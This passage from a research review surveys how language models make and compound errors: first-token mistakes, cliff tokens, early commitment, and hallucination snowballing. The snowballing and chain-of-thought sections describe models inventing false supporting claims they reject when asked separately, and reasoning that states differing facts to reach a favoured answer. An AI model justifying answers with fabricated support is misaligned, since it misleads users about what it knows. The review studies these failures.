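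In the other 40% or so of first mistakes, the probe still classes A as ready after the model has named it. Naming A didn't expose the problem, so a delay between naming and checking can't explain these cases. The hidden states probably contain the same mistake as the text. The probe could also have missed a signal, although its design, if anything, makes detection easier. Besides the classifier, Ye and colleagues trained a small change to the input token vectors, which gives the probe some room to compute readiness itself. Even so, regenerating flagged sentences raised accuracy by only about two points on the hardest problems.

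The 60% figure also doesn't establish the order of events. A reading taken after the model names a quantity shows that the information is there by then, but it may have been there a sentence earlier. To demonstrate a delay, researchers would have to take readings for the same quantity before and after the model names it, and find that they change from ready to not ready.

### When the information arrives in time

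Sometimes a model represents the correct answer before it chooses a wrong token. In the addition experiments by Sun and colleagues, probes could often decode the correct digit from the hidden state at the equals sign, the same state that led the model to output a wrong digit. A delay in computing the correct digit can't explain those errors, so the problem must lie between the hidden state and the choice of token.

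A model may choose a wrong token because decoding compares individual tokens, while the model's support for an answer can be split over several of them. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and each of these can begin an accepted name for the building. "Mos", as in "Moscow", gets 0.312. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "Mos", although the accepted names have about 0.5 between them. Random sampling from the same probabilities would begin an accepted name about half the time.

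To measure how often this happens, they add up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer:

P_mass(c) = Σ p(v | question, text so far), summed over all tokens v in S_c

Here c is the correct answer and S_c is the set of first tokens of its accepted names. Yeom and colleagues asked each of nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 factual questions. Depending on the model, 16% to 47% of the wrong answers had a P_mass of at least 0.2. This share rose with model size in both model families, and they conclude that larger models more often fail on facts they have learned.

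Most of these cases are weak evidence of knowledge. In about 80% of them, the first token the model chose was in S_c, and the answer went wrong later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was always going to write Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish two names that share a first token. Some answers that begin correctly may also be right answers in an unlisted form, because an answer counts as wrong if it contains none of the listed names.

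The remaining cases are strict failures, where P_mass is at least 0.2 but the model starts with a token outside S_c. They make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers. In large models, few of them happen because the correct answer's probability is split across tokens, as in the cathedral example. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, a single token typically held about 99% of that probability, so the other correct tokens added almost nothing. Choosing between groups of tokens with the same meaning, instead of single tokens, corrected only about 2% of the strict failures in those models and about 6% in the corresponding base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

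In most strict failures, the model also didn't discard the answer it supported best. For every instruction-tuned model, the wrong token typically had more probability than all the correct starts combined, by a median factor of 1.13 to 1.65. A 9B model gave the right answer much less support in strict failures than when it answered correctly. An appendix gives the average total probability of the correct starts as about 0.26 in strict failures and 0.79 in correct answers. The averages for the most probable correct token alone were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.78, but the paper's introduction attributes the difference between them to how the model spreads its support.

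Instruction tuning seems to make models give the wrong token a higher probability. In strict failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models, while in base models of similar sizes it mostly stayed near 0.30. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a similar concentration of probability on school mathematics. The base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 70% of problems when forced to start with its most probable first token, and 55% when forced to start with the twentieth most probable. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on one first token, even though it solved about as many problems when it started with any of the alternatives. The first token of a worked solution seems to matter much less than the first token of a short factual answer.

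A more direct test of whether first-token failures hide knowledge is to supply the right first token and let the model finish the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, and it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the supplied token is also a hint, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer.

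As a control, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally probable. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. So the models have some information that favours the correct token, but the preference is modest. It rarely helps them find that token unaided, because they usually continue even more confidently from the wrong token they chose themselves.

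### Single tokens that ruin a trace

In a longer trace, the decisive token can come almost anywhere. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for such tokens by sampling new continuations at each position of a response. To answer one of their questions, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Continuations sampled early in the response most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Once the model wrote "Mia", they switched abruptly to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year.

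*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mathematics, testing seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and sampling 64 continuations at each tested position. A cliff token is one that lowers the share of correct continuations by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one trace, Llama 3.1 8B writes a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most continuations from that point fail.

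To check that these tokens matter, Ko and colleagues drew fresh continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token in each wrong trace. On school-level problems, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. They also sorted the tokens by how the model came to write them:

| Model | Top choice, near certain | Top choice, uncertain | Not the top choice |
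|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% |

Random sampling explains many of these failures. In the Llama models, more than half of the cliff tokens were sampled even though the model gave another token a higher probability. Always choosing the most probable token would prevent this, though it could lead to other mistakes.

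The near-certain cases are harder to explain because no other token came close, which rules out bad luck and split support. They would fit the account by Ye and colleagues if the model writes the token confidently and only then computes what shows it to be wrong. They could equally be errors that the model never represents as errors, as some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied may be. The cliff-token measurements can't distinguish these explanations because they track outcomes, not hidden states. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the share of near-certain cases grows with model size, so bad luck probably explains a smaller share of errors in stronger models.

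A cliff token, one that sharply reduces the chance of success, need not be false. A Qwen3-4B trace on a competition problem contained two cliff tokens, and neither was the arithmetic mistake. A probe for false steps could miss such tokens.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes similar drops in the long traces that Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning mode. In the failed traces it shows, continuations from early points often succeed, but the success rate later falls sharply and stays low. However, Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 wrong traces by the smallest Llama model on competition problems, because the model never had a real chance of solving them.

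### How early the answer settles

If a model's answer settles before most of the reasoning is written, a late error signal is less likely to change the outcome. Researchers often use *commitment* for the point after which the continuation is largely fixed on one answer or path. In measurements from 2026, this point ranged from before the first word of reasoning to the end of the trace.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partial traces. They also cut traces short and asked the models to answer immediately. On exam questions that mostly require recall, both methods could predict the final answer almost from the start, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance and improved gradually over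 the trace, so the written reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer.

These probes predict the answer a model will give, which may be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, using simple yes-or-no arithmetic tasks. At each token, they computed the model's log-odds of ending with "yes" rather than "no", and looked for the point from which the preference stayed firmly on the eventual answer. In Qwen3-4B, this point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable. When the model had to decide whether one sum was larger than another, it got 10 of 64 questions wrong. In 8 of those 10, its preference had settled on the wrong answer before that answer was readable, by about 19 tokens on average. The average across the whole task was 31 tokens, so the preference settled later than usual in these 8 cases.

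In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) decoded whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the decoded direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one, so the direction had some influence on what the model wrote next.

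An early decision can also survive long reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. Across 210 attempts, the model it tested chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Giving the model up to 4,096 tokens to think lowered the error rate by only about 5 percentage points. But this is only one trick question, and the model may never have represented walking as wrong.

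Two other measurements suggest that models don't usually commit this early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, ranked the options in multiple-choice questions that it went on to get wrong. The final wrong option took a lasting lead by the middle of the trace in 33.8% of these errors, and later in the rest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the point after which a model would answer correctly at every later checkpoint was mostly near the end of the trace. Models that could often answer correctly straight from the question became less accurate partway through the reasoning. So a model may not have settled on an answer just because researchers can extract it early.

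Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Language Models Fail* that failures come in two kinds. In a committed failure, the model commits to a wrong path early, while in persistent uncertainty it stays unsure to the end. They trained a classifier to predict failure from the model's uncertainty about each token, using either the opening part of a trace or all of it. If the opening predicts failure better than the whole trace, they infer that the model committed early and that the later tokens only added noise. The opening predicted failure better in 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set. In the other nine, they judged that the full trace was needed.

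The evidence for a clean division is weaker than those counts suggest. Thoria and colleagues classify each combination as a whole, so a "committed" one may contain many traces in which the model was uncertain throughout. In most of the 14 committed combinations, the opening's advantage could be due to chance, and the pooled advantage is just 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also presents the opening's advantage in all 14 as confirmation, but a combination had to show that advantage to count as committed.

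Some failures probably lock in early while others stay uncertain throughout, given how differently DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS behaved on easy and hard questions. The two kinds would need different explanations, because a later signal may have little effect on a trace that locks in early, while a trace that stays uncertain gives the model many chances to change course.

### What a delay can't explain

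Delayed recognition of an error most plausibly explains the first wrong token, and only where the relevant check depends on that token. The clearest case is when a model names A before computing it. A delay doesn't explain the digits that Sun and colleagues could decode in advance, the cliff tokens that a random draw produced, or mistakes that appear in both the hidden states and the text. Nobody has measured how often each of these cases occurs in ordinary reasoning, so we don't know what share of first errors a delay explains.

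This explains much less about what the model writes next. In about 60% of the first mistakes that Ye and colleagues examined, as soon as the model had named A, its hidden states contained the information that A wasn't ready to be computed. The computation behind each later token can use that information, so the model could write that it needs another quantity first.

Models sometimes recover at this stage. Ko and colleagues found that 32.4% of traces with a cliff token still reached the right answer. In the Qwen3-4B trace with two cliff tokens, the chance of success fell to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Boppana and colleagues found such reversals almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply, although they couldn't show consistently that the reversal and the shift happened at the same moment.

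## Snowballing: how an early mistake leads to further false claims

After writing something wrong, a model may correct it, carry it forward, or make new false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied the third case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They hypothesized that a model sometimes commits to a wrong answer and then invents support for it, including claims it rejects when asked about them separately. They called this hallucination snowballing and tested their hypothesis on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023.

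### An answer first, then an explanation

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model answers before it explains, and the question takes more steps than the model can compute for a single token. Yes-or-no questions encourage this. On the ones they used, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's responses and 96% of GPT-4's. They wrote three sets of 500 questions:

- **Primes:** is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? It always is.
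- **Senators:** did any US senator both represent a given state and attend a given college? None did.
- **Flights:** given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer is always no.

All the questions in a set have the same right answer, so a model that answers wrongly has to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime, it said no and explained that the number "can be factored into 13 × 751", but that product is 9763. In a new session, without the first answer in the context, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered "No" both times.

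They repeated this check for the other wrong answers. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
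| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

ChatGPT's results varied widely around its average. It recognised nearly all the flights it had invented, but little more than a third of its false factorisations. (Recalculating its senator figure from the counts, 98 of 153, gives 64%, which would lower the average slightly.) Random sampling can't explain the original errors, because the models always chose the most probable token.

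The first wrong answer doesn't have to conflict with anything the model knows. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "No" is a sensible guess for a model that can't work out in one step whether a number is prime. But unless the model retracts that answer, any factorisation it gives to support it will be false, because the number is prime. GPT-4 could recognise that the explanation was false when asked about it separately.

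The recognition rates may also overstate how well the models recognize their mistakes. "No" is always the right reply when the model checks a proposed factor of a prime, so a model that rejected every factor would score 100%. The rates cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would reject true ones.

Some of the checks were also imprecise. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator educated at the University of Pennsylvania, adding that he had graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended Pennsylvania's law school. Asked separately whether the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater, it said no and named Bowdoin. The two replies are compatible because the check didn't cover the law school. The flight questions give cleaner evidence, since the full list of flights is in the context both times and the model only has to look one up.

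### Reasoning before the answer

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%. Neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions. This is strong evidence that answering too early had caused most of the errors. Snowballing also became much rarer. Out of 1,500 questions, the number of wrong answers that the model justified with claims it rejected when asked about them separately fell from 619 to 123 for ChatGPT and from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4.

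But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it snowballed in 55 of 58 cases. The early mistake could now come in the reasoning instead of the answer. In one trace, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two. It listed a non-existent flight to city C as the third and based its next step on that flight. In a separate session, it correctly identified the flight as non-existent.

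The step-by-step prompt was also less reliable on other models and harder questions. The conference version of the paper (Zhang et al., 2024) added LLaMA 2 70B, whose error rate was 66.7% without the prompt and 66.9% with it. The researchers also combined three problems in one question, for example asking about three numbers at once. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. Most of those errors snowballed, and the researchers found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

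Even a model that reasons at length before it answers can favour a conclusion and then look for support. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes such models stating different facts in response to two versions of a question so that their reasoning supported the same answer to both. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, found that open-weight models reasoning about visual puzzles rarely corrected an early wrong belief and instead invented evidence for it. This resembles snowballing, though it doesn't establish that the models could have recognised the invented evidence as false.

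### Spreading errors and suppressed knowledge

The idea of snowballing combines two claims. The first, *error spread*, is that an early error causes later ones. The second, *suppressed knowledge*, is that the model has the information it needs to avoid a false claim but makes it anyway because of what it has already written. Errors can spread without suppressed knowledge, as when a model that knows nothing about an engineer invents an employer for him.

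In the pens example, the error in "3 × 4 = 14" carries through to the final answer, but the model would still accept the later step, "14 − 2 = 12", in a separate session. The model would show the snowballing Zhang and colleagues looked for if it wrote "3 × 4 = 14, because 4 + 4 + 4 = 14" and then answered 12 when asked for 4 + 4 + 4 in a new session.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how false claims cluster in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. A separate model with web search checked each claim. If a model knows little about a topic, most of its claims may be false, and false claims will then follow one another even if none causes the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the 8B model, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% after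 a supported one. The ratio of these two rates rose with model size, from 1.08 in the 0.6B model to 1.71 in the 8B model.

This is consistent with one error leading to another, but doesn't establish it. Even within one answer, some details are more obscure than others, and neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so they may be wrong for the same reason. A more direct test is to change the first error and see what the model writes next.

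### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran such a test on three models. They asked each model 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and kept 111 answers in which the model had stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. ALLaM-2-7B produced 72 of these, the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B produced 21, and GPT-OSS-120B produced 18.

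One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The right answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but GPT-OSS named a different engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had supposedly demonstrated the lamp. Sadi and colleagues cut the answer off at the wrong name, replaced that name with Fujioka's, and let the model continue. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference material contradicted or didn't support.

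With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of such errors per answer fell from 1.70 to 0.75. These figures leave out five items on which the model refused to continue. The median continuation was 28 words long, compared with 29 in the original answers, so the models didn't avoid errors just by writing less.

Sadi and colleagues used two controls to test whether the models already encoded the truth and the correction had let them use it.

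One control replaced the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact, such as the name Shoichi Tanaka for the arc lamp. If the correct fact helped because it gave the model access to suppressed knowledge, another wrong fact should have helped much less, but it worked about as well. On the 97 items where the model continued after both replacements, 54.6% of the answers had no later errors after the correct fact, compared with 60.8% after the new wrong one.

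That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A rough calculation from the paired results suggests the correct fact's true advantage is unlikely to exceed about 5 percentage points. The models refused to continue 12 times after a wrong fact and 5 times after a correct one. They may sometimes have treated the false facts differently, but this could also be chance.

In the other control, the models had to give the fact on its own, with no earlier answer in the context. If they knew the right answer but the earlier wrong one had blocked it, they should often have succeeded here. They did so on only 2 of 111 items. Among the 50 items where the correct fact had removed every later error, they got just one right. The models never corrected themselves in their original answers, but they mostly didn't know the correct fact.

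On these items, changing the first fact changed what followed, but there is almost no evidence that the wrong fact had suppressed the right one. Sadi and colleagues count an error as caused by commitment only if replacing the wrong fact with the correct one removes the later errors and the model gives the correct fact when asked separately. Just 1 of the 111 errors met both conditions.

Replacing the original wrong fact with a different wrong one reduced later errors as much as replacing it with the truth did, so the experiment supports error spread only in a fairly limited form. Falsehood alone can't explain the later errors in the original answers, and the particular fact seems to matter. For example, GPT-OSS might associate the engineer it named with an employer and a city but generate little about Shoichi Tanaka. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break a chain of details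 built on the original fact.

They also allow that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that the new wording happened to make less likely. This is a real concern because they picked the original answers for containing a wrong fact and a further claim built on it, but didn't select the new continuations this way. Some improvement would therefore be likely after almost any change to the text. Rewording the start of each answer while keeping its original wrong fact would show how much of the fall from 92.5% to 48.1% is due to this.

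### What happens when the model does know

Sadi and colleagues accept the objection that these were rare facts, and that a model can't suppress an answer it never had. They describe their questions as the setting least favourable to an explanation based on knowledge, and suggest repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly on its own.

Their further claim that Zhang and colleagues used facts the models know is only partly right. The models in the earlier study usually got the original question wrong when they had to answer immediately. They could often identify the supporting claim as false, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions whose supporting claims were easy to check.

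Zhang and colleagues therefore asked about the later claim, such as whether 13 divides 9791, while Sadi and colleagues asked about the first fact, such as who developed the lamp. Their control didn't include a separate question about whether the engineer had worked for the employer GPT-OSS gave him, and the model might have answered no. Their result shows that later errors can depend on an earlier one even when the model doesn't know the right answer. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models sometimes reject their own supporting claims.

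In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three models on facts they knew, giving each model only questions it had answered correctly in all six attempts. Before each question, they placed three unrelated questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. The models then got between 11% and 24% of the known questions wrong. When an instruction to be factual replaced the wrong examples, they got between 4% and 12% wrong.

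False text in the context can therefore stop a model from giving an answer it knows. When Simhi and colleagues told the models to be factual regardless of any issues in the text, this corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions. It corrected only 1% to 3% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly, so the earlier knowledge made a difference. But the researchers wrote the wrong examples themselves, and the examples were unrelated to the question that followed. The models may therefore have been copying a pattern of wrong answers rather than defending a mistake of their own.

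### When snowballing is evidence of suppressed knowledge

Snowballing is good evidence of suppressed knowledge if a model makes a false claim after an earlier error but reliably rejects the same claim when the error is not in the context. The model should also accept similar true claims, because otherwise it may be answering "No" to everything. And correcting the earlier error should make the false claim less common. A later error alone is not good evidence of suppressed knowledge, even if it clearly follows from the first.

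A separate question can also be easier than the original task. To explain why 9791 is supposedly not prime, GPT-4 had to find a factor, but in the new session it only had to test one. It may have been able to reject 13 but not yet done so when it wrote "13 × 751". The new session also puts the claim in the user's text instead of the model's own, which may affect how the model treats it.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sadi and colleagues examined the models' hidden states. They compared what models write in different contexts, which can't show that a model internally represented a claim as false while writing it. A wrong answer in isolation also doesn't prove that the hidden states contain no information about the right one, as the probe results of Gekhman and colleagues showed.

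Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to separate correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown questions. With the incorrect examples in the context, the classifiers were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about the kind of error. But known questions may concern more familiar subjects, and a classifier could use that to tell the two kinds of error apart without detecting that the model is contradicting something it knows.

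In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered a model towards the wrong answer by directly changing its hidden states. This could make the model invent a false premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", on a question where it had used a true one without steering. The unsteered model had the right information, but steering may have changed what the model computed about Messi rather than making it contradict information it still represented.

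The flights task would allow a more direct test with an open-weight model such as LLaMA 2 70B, which also invented flights and usually rejected them later. Researchers could train a probe to tell whether a flight is on the list, then apply it when the model writes one that isn't. If the probe classed the flight as missing, the model's hidden states contained that information when it made the false claim. If the probe classed the flight as listed, the model's later "No" more likely came from a check it hadn't done while writing.

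## Why a model's own earlier text pulls it along

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to continue text that somebody else wrote, but when it answers a question, it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it. Even if it would have put 14 after "3 × 4 =", it predicts the next token from the reference text's 12, so it gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

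Sadi and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which models partially recovered from injected errors despite exposure bias. Reinforcement learning reduces the bias because the model trains on its own attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces that remedy to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues. Exposure bias can explain why a model handles its own mistakes badly, but not why it so often continues as if they were correct.

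### When a guess becomes evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a model trained to predict an expert will wrongly treat its own choices as evidence about the world. In their main example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from many such rounds correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize:

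P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. The expert opens each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. That choice enters its context and looks the same as an expert's choice. If the model conditions on it in the usual way, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that.

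The mistake is that the expert's choice depended on where the prize was, while the model's guess didn't. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, which they write with the *do*-operator from the theory of causation:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. If θ is the location of the prize, a the choice and o the contents, the two ways of updating are

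choice as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

choice as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would have made this choice if the prize were at θ. A model that generated the choice itself should drop that term.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to language models in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Suppose a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually looked it up, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and build on it. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions, with feedback on whether they succeeded, removes this kind of delusion. They demonstrated the benefit on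 small models that play simple games, not on language models.

The argument applies only when the expert has information that the model lacks. If the model is also given the prize's location, both ways of updating give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues accept that the delusion has less impact when the visible information already determines the answer. In the pens problem, the text includes both the 3 and the 4, so strictly nothing is hidden. The argument extends to reasoning only if a result the model hasn't reliably computed acts like a hidden fact. That seems plausible for a step deep in a long proof, but much less so for 3 × 4.

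### How trust can outweigh an error signal

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a model could carry a strong error signal and still continue. Suppose 99% of the results stated in training text are right. If the model treats "3 × 4 = 14" like any other stated result, the odds that it is right start at 99 to 1. An internal check then favours "wrong" by 10 to 1, which means that the check gives this reading ten times as often for wrong results as for right ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

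odds of right to wrong = (99 : 1) × (1 : 10) = 99 : 10

The probability that the result is right is 99/109, or about 91%. The check would have to favour "wrong" by more than 99 to 1 before the 14 was more likely to be wrong than right. A probe could still detect the check's output quite easily.

The outcome depends mostly on the 99%, which describes other writers. In the addition experiments by Sun and colleagues, the model got half the sums wrong on one dataset. A model that started from that record would have odds of 1 to 1, and the same check would leave a 1/11, or 9%, probability that the result was right. If the model followed the rule that Ortega and colleagues recommend, it would use only its earlier estimate and the check, and would not treat the appearance of the 14 as evidence.

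The illustration also treats the check as independent evidence, although the same network wrote the 14 and may repeat its mistake in the check. And it assumes that the odds determine what the model writes. Writers don't correct every mistake they notice, so a model could represent the 14 as probably wrong and still predict that "14 − 2" comes next. The calculation offers a possible explanation for why models continue, but it doesn't show that they combine evidence this way.

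It also covers only trust in a particular step. A history full of visible mistakes could affect a model differently, by suggesting that the writer is careless. Douglas and colleagues point out that a model trained on many agents learns to treat an agent's actions as evidence about which agent is acting, and so about what that agent will do next. A model that accurately continues a careless writer's text should therefore add new mistakes.

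### Past errors raise the error rate

A long task can fail even if every step carries the same small risk of error. With accuracy p per step and no corrections, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, this chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues asked whether the risk also grows once the context contains errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

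Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total, then write only the new total. All but the two smallest of the initial seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

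To separate the effect of past errors from that of a long context, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so only new mistakes lowered the score.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length reduced accuracy much less in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation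 of their context, and that a record of mistakes makes further mistakes likely.

Qwen3 models didn't show the effect when their thinking mode let them write a long trace before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't protect Gemma 3 models in the same way, but that test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to write the flawed earlier traces with a program.

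Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for the protection. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Deleting the thinking from earlier turns may also help, because each new turn then starts without it. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If that is why the models did well, they avoided repeating their earlier errors without having to recognise them.

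Removing old turns also helped non-thinking models, which supports the second reason. Instructing models to check the previous total improved Gemma 3's accuracy in early turns but used up its context sooner, while Qwen3's thinking models often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

The thinking result applies to errors in earlier answers, when the model is starting a new trace. It doesn't show what happens when the error is in the trace the model is still writing. If the "14" in the pens problem came from the previous turn, a reasoning model might ignore it and start again from the packs. If the "14" is two lines earlier in the current trace, the model would have to contradict something it has just written.

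Less controlled evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks count as correct is a matter of judgement.

### What happens after a wrong answer

More recent models also do worse after wrong answers. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by placing a wrong solution in the model's own earlier turns and asking the same question again. Accuracy fell by 36% on average in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. It fell by 45% and 39% when the user suggested the wrong solution instead, so the effect isn't limited to text in the model's own turns.

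When the models answered wrongly, they mostly repeated the planted mistake. Nam and colleagues examined the wrong answers of seven smaller models on graduate-level science questions with four options. After two copies of the planted answer, between 45% and 87% of the wrong answers matched it, depending on the model. After ten copies, 75% to 99% did. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

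The models' answers also became more uniform when the planted answer was right, so the models were following an earlier answer whether or not it was a mistake. A model's accuracy without the planted answers barely predicted its accuracy with them. This doesn't fit the Bayesian explanation well, because a model that trusts earlier text only when it can't easily check it should resist better on problems it can solve. But the same question and answer appeared several times, so the models may have been continuing an obvious pattern rather than weighing the answer.

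*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that failed attempts in the context led reasoning models towards structurally similar errors, even with explicit signals that the attempts were wrong. It concludes that the effect is "not merely a verification failure". So even if a model had full access to its error signal, its earlier text might still shape how it approached the problem.

A single wrong value in a model's earlier text can keep affecting what it writes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, number the records in a ledger as it processed them one at a time. Across 20 runs of 400 records, it never miscounted. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, around the hundredth record, to 10 more than the true count, so that a run might read 99, 100, 111. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number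 and hadn't returned to the true count 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The error was easy to see, since the count jumped by 11 between neighbouring lines. But the task told the model to carry the count forward, and adding 1 to the last number would produce the same behaviour, so the model may never have computed anything that marked the 111 as wrong. In another test, Serval used irrelevant text to make the model lose count and then gave it the true count once. This corrected the count for at least five steps in 8 of the 15 runs where the model had gone wrong, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

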